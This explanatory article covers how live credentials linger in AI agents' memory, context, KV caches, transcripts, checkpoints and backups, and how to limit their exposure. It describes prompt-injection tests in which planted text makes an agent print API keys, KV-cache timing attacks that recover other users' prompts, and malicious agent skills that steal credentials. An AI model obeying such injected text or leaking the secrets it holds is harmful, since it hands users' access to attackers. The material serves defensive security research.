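# How live credentials persist in the memory, logs and checkpoints of AI agents, and how to limit their exposure

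## How agents use credentials and where copies are left

A credential, often called a secret, is data that proves to a computer service who is making a request. Passwords are the familiar kind. Programs more often use API keys, which identify them to a service's programming interface (API), or access tokens, which a service issues to let them do certain things on someone's behalf. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, sorted the credentials handled by add-on packages for AI agents into nine types, including database logins, private encryption keys and the recovery phrases of cryptocurrency wallets.

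Many credentials are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, with no further proof of identity. GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, issues access tokens of this kind. If a developer's token allows changes to a company's code, a stranger who finds a copy of it in an old log file can usually change the code too, from another computer.

AI agents need credentials because they act on other systems, and the way they work produces a lot of copies.

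### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools for acting on files, programs and services. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, builds the prompts, runs the tools and stores the records. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request with instructions and a list of tools, and sends them to a model server. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to run a command. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

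The model's context is the text it receives at each step. It includes the earlier messages and tool results, which Codex resends in full every time. OpenAI's interface offers a way to refer to an earlier response instead, but Bolin explains that Codex avoids it partly to support customers with zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after answering a request. When the context approaches its maximum size, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with something shorter.

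Harnesses also keep records. A transcript is the stored record of one session's messages, tool calls and tool results. A trace records the same steps in a more structured form, for debugging, monitoring or training. A checkpoint is saved state that a run can resume from or roll back to. One file can serve as both transcript and checkpoint. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes every message and tool result to a plain-text file on the user's disk and uses that file to resume or rewind the session, according to the company's guide *How Claude Code works*.

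### Three things called model memory

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a beta list for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. In the first entry, MCP01 ("Token Mismanagement & Secret Exposure"), OWASP warns about credentials written directly into code, tokens that stay valid for a long time, and secrets that remain in "model memory or protocol logs". Attackers may obtain these through debug traces, a compromised context or prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads.

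"Model memory" is an ambiguous phrase. It can refer to three different places, and a credential lasts for a different time in each.

Process memory is the working memory of a running program. Both the harness and the model server have it, and the model server usually runs on a provider's machines. A credential in process memory normally disappears when the program ends, but a memory dump can copy it to disk. Claude Code has a command that writes a dump of the harness's memory. Anthropic's *claude directory*, the reference for the files Claude Code keeps, warns that this dump contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held, and that neither of the product's two clean-up mechanisms deletes it.

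The context is the second place where copies are left. While a session runs, a credential in the context is available to the model at every step, and the model can repeat it in an answer or put it into a tool call. The model server also keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate values for text it has already processed so that it need not process that text again. These values are not readable text, but the server computes them from the text, including any credential in it. According to *API and data retention*, Anthropic holds them in memory for the lifetime of the cache and deletes them promptly afterwards. The company treats this as compatible with zero data retention, so data derived from a prompt can remain briefly in the server's memory even under that promise.

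Some agents also keep notes from one session to the next. Claude Code stores its notes in a folder of text files called auto memory. Each new session begins with an empty conversation, but the harness loads up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file into the context. If the agent has written a working command with a token in it in that part of the file, the token enters every later session in the project. The automatic deletion of old transcripts does not remove these notes.

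Secrets that a model memorised during training are a separate problem. They are stored in its weights, so cleaning up a session cannot remove them.

### One token through one step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why uploads to GitHub keep failing. The developer's token is in an environment variable named GITHUB_TOKEN. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts and, by default, passes to the programs it starts. The harness therefore starts with the token in its process memory. Anthropic's *Environment variables* says that, for Claude Code, a variable set in a terminal lasts for that terminal session, while one in a settings file is loaded at every launch. Deleting the line from the settings file does not remove the value from a session that is already running.

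The model now outputs a request to run a diagnostic script. The harness starts a process for the script, and this tool process inherits the variable. Chen and colleagues describe this arrangement as ambient authority, meaning that an add-on inherits all the host process's permissions and nobody authorises its use of each credential. A harness can filter the variables it passes on. *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex setting that can pass all variables, a minimal set or none, and can also strip variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. That name filter would catch GITHUB_TOKEN but miss the same token under the name GH_PAT.

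The tool process may last a second or a whole session. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, written for developers who build their own harness, describes a shell process that stays alive across tool calls and keeps its variables. Claude Code runs each command in a separate process, and Anthropic notes that a variable set in one command does not persist to the next.

So far the token has stayed in process memory. The script then prints the complete request it sent to GitHub, including the token, which is ordinary for a diagnostic script. In a conventional program, that line might scroll off the screen. But Chen and colleagues point out that agent frameworks capture printed output and put it into the context, because the model needs the result to choose its next step.

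The next request carries the token to the provider, and so do the requests after it, until the session ends or compaction drops that part of the history. If the agent makes forty more requests with the output still in context, the harness sends the token forty times. What the provider keeps depends on the contract:

- For ordinary API customers, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. The exceptions include legal duties and content that its safety systems flag, which it may keep for up to two years.
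- OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses, and OpenAI's *Your data* gives a default limit of 30 days for them, also with exceptions.
- Consumer accounts that let Anthropic use their data to improve its models had a five-year retention period in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.
- Zero data retention removes the stored copy in ordinary cases, but Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5.2 among them, require 30-day retention. An older-style agreement does not cover them unless Anthropic expressly authorises it.

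None of these contracts requires anything to be deleted from the developer's own disk. Claude Code saves the script's output there in an unencrypted transcript, protected only by the operating system's file permissions. According to Anthropic's reference, if a command prints a credential, the value ends up in the transcript file. Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days by default, but users can shorten the period to one day, extend it, or turn transcripts off. Willison (2025), a developer who had 379 megabytes of transcripts, called the deletion a "nasty default behavior" and published a one-line setting that delays it for 274 years.

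A checkpoint may hold another copy of the token. The transcript serves as a checkpoint because Claude Code can resume a session from it, and forking a session copies the whole history into a second one. Claude Code also saves a file's contents before editing it, so editing a configuration file that contains the token leaves a copy of the token in the saved version. A snapshot of a whole sandbox, the isolated environment in which some agents run commands, may include the memory of running processes and any token held there.

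The table lists the copies from this one step, with the default periods for Claude Code and Anthropic's API where a period exists.

| Copy of the token | Who can read it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment of the terminal and harness | Programs under the same user account; the machine's administrators | The end of both processes; a settings file brings it back at the next launch |
| Environment of the tool process | The script and whatever it starts; programs under the same account | The end of the process |
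| Context, in the harness's memory | The model, and anyone who can get the agent to repeat it | The end of the session, or compaction if the summary omits the token |
| KV cache (as derived values) | Software and administrators with access to the model server's memory | The end of the cache's lifetime |
| Stored request at the provider | The provider's authorised staff and systems | The provider's deletion, within 30 days unless an exception applies |
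| Local transcript | Programs under the same account; anyone with a backup of the disk | Automatic deletion after 30 days, or the user |
| Checkpoint or forked session | Anyone who can open or restore it | Deletion of that checkpoint or session |

Claude Code's purge command deletes a project's transcripts, notes and saved file versions. It does not delete the provider's copy or the memory dumps, and it leaves two folders, one of them for backups, because their contents do not belong to a single project. It also does not delete backups made by other software. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) gives the example of backup tools that send MCP servers' configuration files to cloud storage. These servers connect an agent to outside services, and their configuration files often hold long-term credentials. A tool that backs up the home folder would copy transcripts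 in the same way.

### The exposure window

A leftover copy is dangerous only while the credential still works. The exposure window is the time during which at least one readable copy of a credential still works. Let copy $i$ be readable from its creation at time $c_i$ until its deletion at time $d_i$, and let $T$ be the moment when the credential stops working, through expiry or revocation, whichever comes first. (Revocation means that the issuing service cancels the credential early.) The window is then the union of one interval per copy:

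$$W = \bigcup_i \, [\,c_i, \min(d_i, T)\,)$$

If the intervals overlap without gaps, the window closes at $\min(\max_i d_i,\; T)$. Only the latest of the deletion times affects this result, so deleting a copy closes the window sooner only if that copy would have outlasted all the others. $T$ limits every interval, including those of copies that nobody knows about.

For example, a GitHub token is valid for 90 days from day 0, and an agent prints it on day 10. The copies in process memory and the KV cache disappear the same day, while the local transcript and the provider's stored request last until day 40. On the night of day 10, a backup program copies the transcript to cloud storage, where it stays indefinitely. The developer notices the problem on day 11. This example counts only these stray copies, not the one the developer keeps on purpose.

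| What the developer does on day 11 | Last working copy | End of window | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Backup | Day 90 | 80 days |
| Deletes the transcript | Backup | Day 90 | 80 days |
| Deletes the transcript and the backup | Provider's stored request | Day 40 | 30 days |
| Revokes the token | None | Day 11 | 1 day |

Deleting the transcript alone does not shorten the exposure window, but deleting the backup as well shortens it by 50 days. To shorten it as much as revoking the token would, the developer would also have to get the provider to delete its copy on the same day and be certain that no other copy exists. Somebody might, for example, have read the transcript on day 10 and saved the token. That copy has no deletion date and the developer cannot reach it, but it too becomes useless once the token stops working.

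Revocation also has a weakness, because someone must first notice the theft. *Agent Proxy*, documentation from Infisical, a company that sells software for managing secrets, says that a stolen key works from anywhere until someone notices and replaces it. Expiry is automatic. If the token in the example had lasted one day instead of 90, and the developer had created it on the morning of day 10, the window would have closed by the next morning.

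The length of the window measures opportunity, not harm. A file that any program on a laptop can open counts the same as a request log in a provider's restricted storage, and the length doesn't reflect what the token permits. Deleting a copy has some value even if it doesn't shorten the window, because it leaves fewer places to take the token from.

### From a copy to an attack

A copy does no damage until someone obtains the credential and uses it, or until the agent misuses it. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, break the path to damage into five stages. (The title plays on the other meaning of "token", the unit of text that a model processes.)

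1. Introduction: a reusable secret appears in a user's message, a prompt template, a source file, a tool definition or the configuration of an MCP server.
2. Propagation: the context, conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages duplicate it.
3. Trigger: a prompt injection, a malicious tool response or an ordinary model error leads to a request for disclosure or misuse.
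4. Execution: the credential authorises some action, such as reading or deleting data, or moving on into other systems.
5. Persistence: a long-lived bearer token goes on working outside the original agent, session or company.

"Persistence" here refers to the credential, not its copies. In terms of the exposure window, propagation creates the intervals, and persistence means that $T$ is late.

The GitHub example fits the chain with two adjustments. The first is to add environment variables to the points of introduction. Kenney and colleagues do not list them, although printing a single line copied the token from a variable to most of the places in their second stage. The second is that the trigger is not always necessary, because someone who steals a laptop backup can search the transcripts for strings that look like tokens without sending the agent anything. Researchers have nevertheless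 studied the third stage most, as Kenney and colleagues observe, and much of that work concerns prompt injection rather than theft from stored records.

Kenney and colleagues use the chain mainly to sort out which defences can work at which stage. They argue that the first two stages can be avoided by design. If no reusable credential ever enters the context or any part of the system that the agent can read, most of the copies are never made. This is the argument for credential injection, in which software outside the agent's reach adds the real credential to a request at the moment of use. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which has a product of this kind, but they do not claim that it deals with the last two stages. An agent that has never held the GitHub token can still delete a repository if the token added to its requests allows it.

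## Laboratory studies of secrets in process and GPU memory

When a process that held a GitHub token ends, the operating system takes back its memory and other programs can't read the token, but it may stay in the memory chips for much longer. By default, Linux clears a page of memory only when it hands the page to another process. Until then, anyone who can read the whole machine's memory can still read the token. Experiments from 2004 onwards found that data can remain in memory this way for weeks.

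### Why a secret outlives its use

Environment variables are the easiest copies to read. On Linux, the file `/proc/<pid>/environ` shows the environment a process started with, and other processes under the same user account can normally read it. Deleting a variable inside the running program does not change the file. If a harness reads an API key at startup and then removes the variable, tool processes it starts later do not inherit the key. However, a command that the agent runs under the same account can still read the key from the harness's `environ` file.

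A program with a debugger's permissions can read all of another process's memory, which is how the attackers behind the March 2025 tj-actions compromise took secrets from build machines.

Ordinary use of the token makes more copies of it. To send the token to GitHub, a program puts it into a request header. A networking library then copies the header into an outgoing request, and an encryption library may copy the request into its own buffer. The program later frees this memory, but freeing only marks the space as available, so the old contents stay until something overwrites them.

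Programmers in Python and JavaScript, the languages of many agent harnesses, mostly cannot overwrite a buffer before freeing it, as a C programmer can. Strings in both languages are immutable, so an attempt to change one creates a second string and leaves the first for the runtime to reclaim later, usually without clearing it. Both languages also have byte arrays that a program can overwrite, but these stop helping once the token has to be converted to a string for a library.

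Data in memory can also end up on disk. When memory runs short, the operating system may move rarely used pages to a swap file. When a program crashes, the system may save its memory in a file called a core dump. Both kinds of copy remain after the process ends or the machine loses power.

### Experiments on ordinary computers

Searching a computer's memory for a known password misses many copies, because programs re-encode the password as they pass it along. In *Understanding Data Lifetime via Whole System Simulation*, Chow, Pfaff and colleagues (2004) therefore simulated an entire computer. Their simulator, TaintBochs, tracked which bytes of memory were sensitive. When someone typed a password, it marked the keystrokes as sensitive, and whenever an instruction copied a marked byte or computed something from it, TaintBochs marked the result too. The researchers could then trace a marked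 byte to the line of code that had written it.

The researchers tested the Mozilla browser, the Emacs text editor and a Windows 2000 login, among others. The test most like an agent's tool call used the Apache web server, which received a password over the network and passed it to a short Perl script. The script ignored the password, but after Apache finished the request, complete readable copies remained in the kernel's network buffer, in Apache's input and output buffers, in the pipe between the two programs, in Perl's file buffer and in two Perl strings. A harness that passes a credential to a tool process through a pipe may leave copies in the same layers.

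Some repairs were easy. Chow and colleagues changed Mozilla's string code to overwrite each string before freeing it, which halved the amount of labelled data in the browser's memory with no noticeable loss of speed.

The simulation located the copies but could not measure how long they would last on a machine in daily use. A year later, *Shredding Your Garbage* (Chow, Pfaff and colleagues, 2005) measured this directly. On Linux, a test program filled 64 megabytes of memory with recognisable 20-byte stamps, freed the memory and exited. When idle, Windows cleared pages that processes had freed, so the Windows test used a network buffer instead. A second program then scanned the whole memory once a day on three machines that the researchers and their colleagues used for work.

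After 14 days, between 23 kilobytes and 3 megabytes of stamps remained, depending on the machine. Of the three machines, a Linux server retained the least, but it still had about 7 kilobytes after 28 days, mostly in small gaps that later data never filled. That is roughly one stamp in 9,000, so a single copy of a token would be unlikely to survive, but programs usually make more than one. Restarting did not reliably clear the stamps either, as some laptops kept many of them through 30 seconds without power.

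They proposed secure deallocation, which clears memory automatically when a program frees it or shortly afterwards. To see how much this would help, they recorded every read and write in eight programs. The table gives average data lifetimes for five of these programs.

| Program | From first write to last use | Until the program freed the memory | Until something overwrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
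| Mozilla (browser) | 11 s | 21 s | 40 s |
| Thunderbird (mail) | 5 s | 10 s | 34 s |
| sshd (remote login server) | 0 s | 0 s | 5 s |
| Python, computing prime numbers | 24 s | 23 s | 59 s |
| ls (lists files) | 1 s | 2 s | 65 s |

The columns cover slightly different sets of data, which is why Python's second figure is lower than its first. The last column is too favourable because it leaves out data that nothing overwrote during the run. Mozilla, for example, wrote and then freed 94 megabytes, and 14 of those were still intact when the run ended.

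Secure deallocation, which clears memory when a program frees it, slowed most workloads by roughly 1%. It does not clear memory that the program keeps. An agent harness holds the conversation in memory for the whole session, so if a token has entered the conversation, secure deallocation would clear stray copies of it but not the copy in the conversation itself.

In 2008, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues followed up the observation about restarts in *Lest We Remember*. They cut the power to six computers and measured how quickly the memory decayed. At normal temperatures, the fastest-decaying memory lost everything in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest in about 35. When they cooled the chips to around −50 °C with an upturned can of air duster, fewer than 1% of the bits typically decayed in ten minutes. They recovered the keys of several disk-encryption products from memory preserved this way.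 They also recovered a user's login password from Mac OS X and private keys from Apache web servers.

Encryption keys were convenient targets because programs store values computed from a key next to the key itself, and Halderman and colleagues used these values to correct errors. With 10% of the bits decayed, they could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, a standard cipher, within seconds. A GitHub token has no such values stored with it, although several damaged copies of the token might also make errors correctable. The attack also requires physical possession of a machine that is running, suspended or just switched off, so it is a much greater concern for a stolen laptop with an agent session open than for a server in a guarded data centre.

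### Model responses left in GPU memory

Model servers do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which have small, fast working areas called local memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, disclosed that some GPUs did not clear these areas between programs. In the basic test, one program wrote known values to local memory while another, belonging to a different user or container, read whatever was there. Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven vendors and found leftover data on devices from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD. On one large AMD GPU, the second program could collect about 181 megabytes during a single query to a seven-billion-parameter model.

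This was enough to reconstruct the model's side of another user's chat. The attacker needed no special privileges, only the ability to run GPU programs on the same machine. But the demonstration did not recover a credential, and a token would appear in the model's responses only if the model repeated it. The recovered text also contained errors, such as "Facebook" where the model had written something else. A chat is still readable with a wrong word in it, but one wrong character makes a token useless. The researchers had also modified the software they attacked, replacing one of the model program's calculation routines with a more conventional one of their own.

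Only some affected devices had fixes when the report appeared in January 2024. Apple had fixed its A17 and M3 processors, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked. Qualcomm had a firmware patch for some devices. Google had found that some Imagination GPUs leaked, and Imagination had released a fix in December 2023. AMD was still investigating. Nvidia, whose GPUs run most large commercial model servers, confirmed that its devices did not have the flaw.

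### Prompts recovered from KV caches

The KV cache has since drawn more attention than local memory, because servers often share it between prompts. If two prompts begin with the same text, the server can process that text once and use the stored values for both.

Sharing a cache between users lets an attacker test guesses about their prompts. *CachePrune* (2026) describes the general procedure, in which an attacker with an ordinary account sends a guess at part of another user's prompt. If the cache already holds matching entries, the server responds sooner or moves the request up its queue. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order of the queue, can reconstruct other users' prompts with only an ordinary user's access.

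OSV's *GHSA-4qjh-9fv9-r85r* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a timing flaw in vLLM, a widely used model server. In the test it reports, response times separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly once two prompts shared their first eight tokens, the units of text that a model processes. OSV's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of only 2.6 out of 10 and lists versions before 0.9.0 as vulnerable.

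Would this work on a credential? Suppose a key consists of $m$ text tokens, each with $V$ possible values. Guessing the whole key at once takes up to $V^m$ attempts. If the server's response reveals a match after every $b$ text tokens, the attacker can confirm the key piece by piece, in at most

$$\frac{m}{b}\,V^b$$

attempts. With $m = 20$ and $V = 1{,}000$, a server that reveals each text token separately ($b = 1$) reduces $10^{60}$ attempts to 20,000. A server that matches only blocks of ten leaves $2 \times 10^{30}$, which is still hopeless. Where matching starts from the beginning of the prompt, the attacker must also know everything that comes before the key. And each guess may itself enter the cache and confuse later tests. Ordinary sentences are far easier, because a language model can predict likely continuations, and the published attacks aim at recovering prompts rather than random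 keys.

*KeyPooling* (2026) demonstrated such an attack outside the laboratory, recovering prompt text through a commercial relay, a service that forwards its customers' requests to model providers. If a relay sends all its customers' requests under one shared account, the provider cannot tell the customers apart and may share a cache among them.

An attacker who obtains the cache itself can recover the prompt without a timing attack. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) assumes an attacker who has both the stored cache and the model's weights, and builds on the fact that each cache entry corresponds to one text token of the prompt. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes three attacks by Luo and colleagues that reconstruct user input from cached values, for which the cache of a single model layer is enough. A key's randomness should offer little protection here, since the attacker can test candidates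 without querying the server. But this attacker needs a provider's level of access, and a provider can usually read the prompt anyway, so the finding matters most where a service protects its prompts well but stores its caches less securely.

People who run a model on their own computer avoid the shared cache but not every side channel. In 2025 work covered by the same survey, Gao and colleagues inferred text tokens from a local model's use of the processor's hardware cache, without privileged access to the victim's system.

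### Memory leaks in model servers

Software flaws come closer to exposing live credentials. In 2026 the security company Cyera found one in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) explains that a malformed model file could make the server read past the end of a buffer and give the attacker the contents of neighbouring memory. The attacker needed network access to the server but no account.

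In the demonstration, three people chatted with a model on the server while Cyera attacked it. The recovered memory contained their prompts, system prompts and environment variables from the host machine. Servers often keep API keys in environment variables, and OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* lists API keys among the possible contents of leaked memory. Cyera's account does not name any specific key it recovered, so the demonstration shows that an attacker could read environment variables, but not that Cyera obtained a working key.

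An agent puts more into that memory. If a developer connects Claude Code to an Ollama server, every tool's output passes through it, including the GitHub token that the diagnostic script printed.

Sources disagree about how many servers were open to attack. Cyera counted about 300,000 on the public internet and wrote that Ollama accepts connections from any network by default. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* says that default deployments accept connections only from the same machine. At least part of the difference comes from how people install Ollama, since the standard program listens only locally, while the official container image listens on all interfaces.

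Ollama 0.17.1 fixed the flaw, which Cyera had reported on 2 February. Cyera confirmed a proposed fix on 25 February and warned that month that, without a security notice, users would not know the update was urgent. The flaw received no public identifier until 1 May. Meanwhile, Jeremy Brown had reported a very similar flaw, found with the help of AI. CERT Coordination Center's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) listed no patch for this second flaw on 22 April, because the centre had been unable to reach Ollama. Cyera advised anyone whose server had been reachable from the internet to update the software and replace the server's credentials.

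Flaws in vLLM have exposed other users' data more narrowly. MITRE's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes an arithmetic error that could give one user part or all of another user's result when the server processed their requests in the same batch. vLLM 0.27.0 fixed it. Secualive's *JVNDB-2026-020989* (2026) describes an error that left part of a result unfilled, so it still contained earlier data from GPU memory, possibly from other users' requests. Both entries concern data in requests and results, so a credential would be at risk only if it had appeared in one.

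A leak can be serious even if it contains no user data. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*, an error message from vLLM revealed a memory address, which reduced the number of guesses needed to locate the program's memory from four billion to about eight. An attacker could combine this leak with another flaw to run code on the server, and that code could read the server's environment variables directly.

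More flaws of this general kind are likely. In *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, Tokarev and Itach (2026) reported ten in llama.cpp, which many programs use to run models locally. Its programmers manage memory by hand, which makes such errors easy to make. Five of the ten still had no official patch on 1 June 2026, and Tokarev and Itach published their own patches.

### Countermeasures and their limits

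The oldest countermeasure is to overwrite a secret as soon as the program has finished with it. Chow and colleagues pointed out that compilers often delete the overwriting instruction because nothing reads the buffer afterwards. Many cryptographic libraries written by experienced programmers had this problem. C now has overwriting functions that compilers must leave in place, but they clear only the buffer that the programmer names, and they don't run if the program crashes first.

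Go has a more thorough tool, the experimental runtime/secret package, introduced in Go 1.26 in February 2026. It runs a chosen function and then erases the registers and stack memory that the function used. It erases the function's new heap memory only after the garbage collector finds that nothing refers to it. The package is mainly for cryptographic code, and it can't clear a token that the program still holds elsewhere or the copy in the process's starting environment. Linux's init_on_free boot option clears kernel-managed memory whenever a program or the kernel releases it. This is close to what Chow and colleagues proposed for the kernel, but it does not clear memory that a program frees internally and keeps for reuse.

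Locking a page in memory keeps it out of the swap file but not out of a hibernation file, and a hypervisor can write a virtual machine's entire memory to disk without the guest operating system detecting it. The Linux call memfd_secret gives stronger protection by creating an area of memory that the kernel removes from its own general map. This stops many kernel exploits and debugging tools from reading the area, and the system cannot hibernate while it is in use. But the program has to put the secret there and use it from there. Once a networking library copies the token into a request header, the new copy is in ordinary memory.

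Disabling core dumps removes one route for secrets to reach disk. The risk is an old one. Chow and colleagues mention a file server running Solaris that saved its core dumps, which included passwords, in a directory open to anonymous users. On Linux, setting the maximum core file size to zero may not be enough, because the kernel does not enforce that limit when it passes dumps to a crash-reporting program. The setting also has no effect on dumps that an application writes itself, such as those from Claude Code's memory-dump command.

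Administrators can use a common Linux setting to stop a program from attaching a debugger to processes it did not start. This setting does not protect the environ file, which has a weaker permission check. A process can protect the file by marking itself as closed to inspection, but the mark normally disappears when the process starts a new program. Running the agent's commands under a separate user account is simpler and prevents them from attaching a debugger or reading the file, provided that they cannot gain administrator rights.

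The direct defence for KV caches is to give each customer a separate one. vLLM and SGLang, another model server, already support this, but *KeyPooling* notes that relays must pass along the customer's identity at every step, including retries. Separate caches also slow the server and use more memory, since it must process the same text again for each customer. Some newer schemes, such as *CachePrune*, therefore share harmless text and isolate the sensitive parts, so they protect a secret only if they recognise it.

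Scrambling the stored values is another option. *LLMs in Cloud* reports that KV-Cloak, the defence Luo and colleagues proposed, reduced the reconstructions from their attacks to random noise with little loss of accuracy. *When Shuffling Fails* (2026), however, is about recovering text tokens from scrambled caches.

Confidential computing uses hardware to encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the owner of the physical machine can't read it. It would not have stopped the Ollama leak, because a server reads its own memory in decrypted form and the flaw made the server disclose that memory. It also protects data only while it stays inside the protected hardware. *Shadow in the Cache* assumes an attacker who can't observe the computation running in a confidential-computing service but can take the KV cache that the service has moved to outside storage, so the service has to protect that copy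 separately.

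## Surveys of agent skills, transcripts and settings files

An attacker can find credentials in a public code repository just by searching it, whereas taking one from process memory requires some access to the machine or a flaw in a program running on it. In 2026 several groups searched public sites for credentials that AI agents had handled, and found them in add-ons, in settings files and in transcripts that developers had published along with their code.

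### Credentials in agent skills

An agent skill is an add-on that pairs written instructions with scripts. The instructions, usually in a file named SKILL.md, enter the model's context and explain when and how to run the scripts. Chen and colleagues took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace with 170,226 skills, on 12 February 2026 and randomly sampled 17,022 of them. They looked for credentials that reached people or places that the skill's stated job did not require.

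The researchers first filtered the skills by keyword, keeping those whose text or code contained terms such as "token", the opening characters of well-known key formats, or code that reads environment variables. This removed 8,343 skills. For matches in written instructions, they examined a three-sentence window and kept the skill if the window also mentioned an action such as sending or logging, or if it resembled a prompt injection or a request to paste in a key. For matches in code, they used a program to parse the file and kept the skill if the credential was passed to a call that prints, writes a file or sends data over the network. These checks left 3,156 candidates.

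The researchers then ran each candidate in a sandbox with Claude Code, placing mock credentials in environment variables, configuration files and the skill's own login settings. Each mock credential carried a marker unique to the skill, so they could trace a leak to its source. They tested each skill on its advertised job three times in ordinary conditions and three times with hostile text in the material it processed, such as a web page containing instructions to output the API key. The 1,427 skills that showed signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or one hostile run went on to the last stage.

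Many of these were legitimate. A skill that looks up share prices, for example, has to send a key to the service that supplies them. Three of the paper's authors therefore compared what each skill did with what its documentation described. They labelled 907 skills benign, 437 vulnerable through negligence and 83 malicious. Their separate judgements agreed closely, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

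The 520 vulnerable and malicious skills are 3.1% of the sample. At that rate, the whole marketplace would have about 5,200. Because the sample is so large, the margin of error is only about plus or minus 0.3 percentage points.

The method's limits matter more, and most of them would make the count too low. The detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, examined one function at a time, and lost track of a secret once the code copied it to another variable. Each sandbox run ended after 120 seconds. A mock key also fails at the first real login, so a skill that prints its token only after logging in successfully may have looked safe.

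Chen and colleagues sorted the problems into ten patterns, four of them negligent and six malicious.

| Pattern | What it looks like | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| *Negligent* | | *1,371* |
| Information exposure | A script prints a token to the console | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials | A key stands in the source code or documentation | 249 |
| Insecure storage | A script passes a password as a command-line argument or in a web address | 110 |
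| Artifact leakage | A key stays behind in a temporary file, cache or command history | 5 |
| *Malicious* | | *337* |
| Remote exploitation | A hidden program gives an attacker control of the machine | 176 |
| Defence evasion | An encoding disguises a harmful command | 116 |
| Credential compromise | A script steals environment variables or login keys | 28 |
| Data exfiltration | A script records keystrokes or sends data to an attacker | 12 |
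| Resource hijacking | A script mines cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Persistence | A script keeps a way back into the machine open | 1 |

The 1,708 issues include backdoors and cryptocurrency miners as well as leaked credentials. An attacker can use a backdoor to read every credential on the machine, but a miner may not touch any. The paper's best-known figure, 73.5% for debug printing, is a share of the 1,371 issues caused by negligence. Debug printing accounts for 59% of all 1,708.

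Most of the malicious skills had harmless-sounding descriptions. One, weather-data-fetcher, offered weather forecasts, but its script read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker's web address. Another, bybit-trading, contained a disguised command that downloaded a program that imitated a macOS password dialog and watched the clipboard for keys. SkillsMP has removed all 83 malicious skills.

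A scanner that reads only code would miss most of the 520, because in 397 of them the leak is visible only to someone who reads the instructions and the code together. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to pass the user's key to a function that forwards it to an address the instructions never mention.

### How printed output reaches the context

Developers have long printed tokens while debugging to check that a script has picked up the right one, and some forget to remove the print statement before publishing.

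When an agent runs the script, the token passes from the tool result into the context, later requests and any transcript, as in the GitHub example. The harness collects both standard output, which is for ordinary messages, and standard error, which is for problems. Text that the script writes to a log file does not take this route unless the agent opens the file.

One skill in the sample, google-workspace, connected agents to Google's office programs and printed both an access token and a refresh token in this way. The refresh token is usually worth more to a thief because it can be used to obtain new access tokens. Chen and colleagues note that someone could get both tokens by asking the agent to show them in its output, without attacking the code. They confirmed the leak in the sandbox with a prompt injection.

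The study counts a token as leaked if it reaches any channel that the skill's job does not require, even if only the developer's own agent has seen it. On a private laptop, though, printing a token has not yet given it to a stranger, so the 1,007 printing issues are best read as a count of chances for a stranger to obtain a token.

The paper's abstract needs a similar adjustment where it claims that 89.6% of leaked credentials are "immediately exploitable". The figure refers to 466 of the 520 skills, and the credentials in the sandbox were mock ones. The paper also describes these 466 skills as leaking during normal execution, which does not fit well with its own classification, in which only 283 of the 520 leaked in at least two of their three ordinary runs. The other 237, according to the paper, behaved normally until the researchers added hostile text. At least 183 of the 466 must therefore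 have leaked only once in ordinary use or only under attack.

### Hardcoded keys and their copies

Developers had hardcoded real API keys, passwords or other secrets into the published files of 107 skills, and anyone could copy them without running anything.

About 72% of these skills had an AI assistant such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT mentioned in their project history. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that coding assistants spread insecure habits, but they give no matching figure for skills without hardcoded credentials. That figure might be similar, since people who publish add-ons for AI agents probably use AI for much of their programming. The 72% is therefore weak evidence that the assistants caused the problem.

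After the researchers reported their findings, developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases. But the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a repository that other people maintain separately. Forks do not receive deletions from the original, and the paper describes developers removing credentials but not revoking them, so some of the keys in those forks may still work. Malicious code spread in the same way, with one payload appearing in 330 files across 70 repositories under 15 skill names.

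### What coding agents write to disk

Developers publish skills on purpose, but a coding agent also produces files as a by-product of its work, and many users never look at them. The main ones for Claude Code are below. The tilde (~) stands for the user's home folder, and a path without one is inside the project folder.

| File or folder | Contents | How a credential gets in |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.claude/projects/` | Transcripts, as text with one record per line; 30 days by default | A command prints it, or the user pastes it into the chat |
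| `.claude/settings.local.json` | One user's settings for one project, including approved commands | The user approves a command that contains it |
| `.claude/settings.json` | Settings that a team shares | Someone puts it in a saved command or an environment variable |
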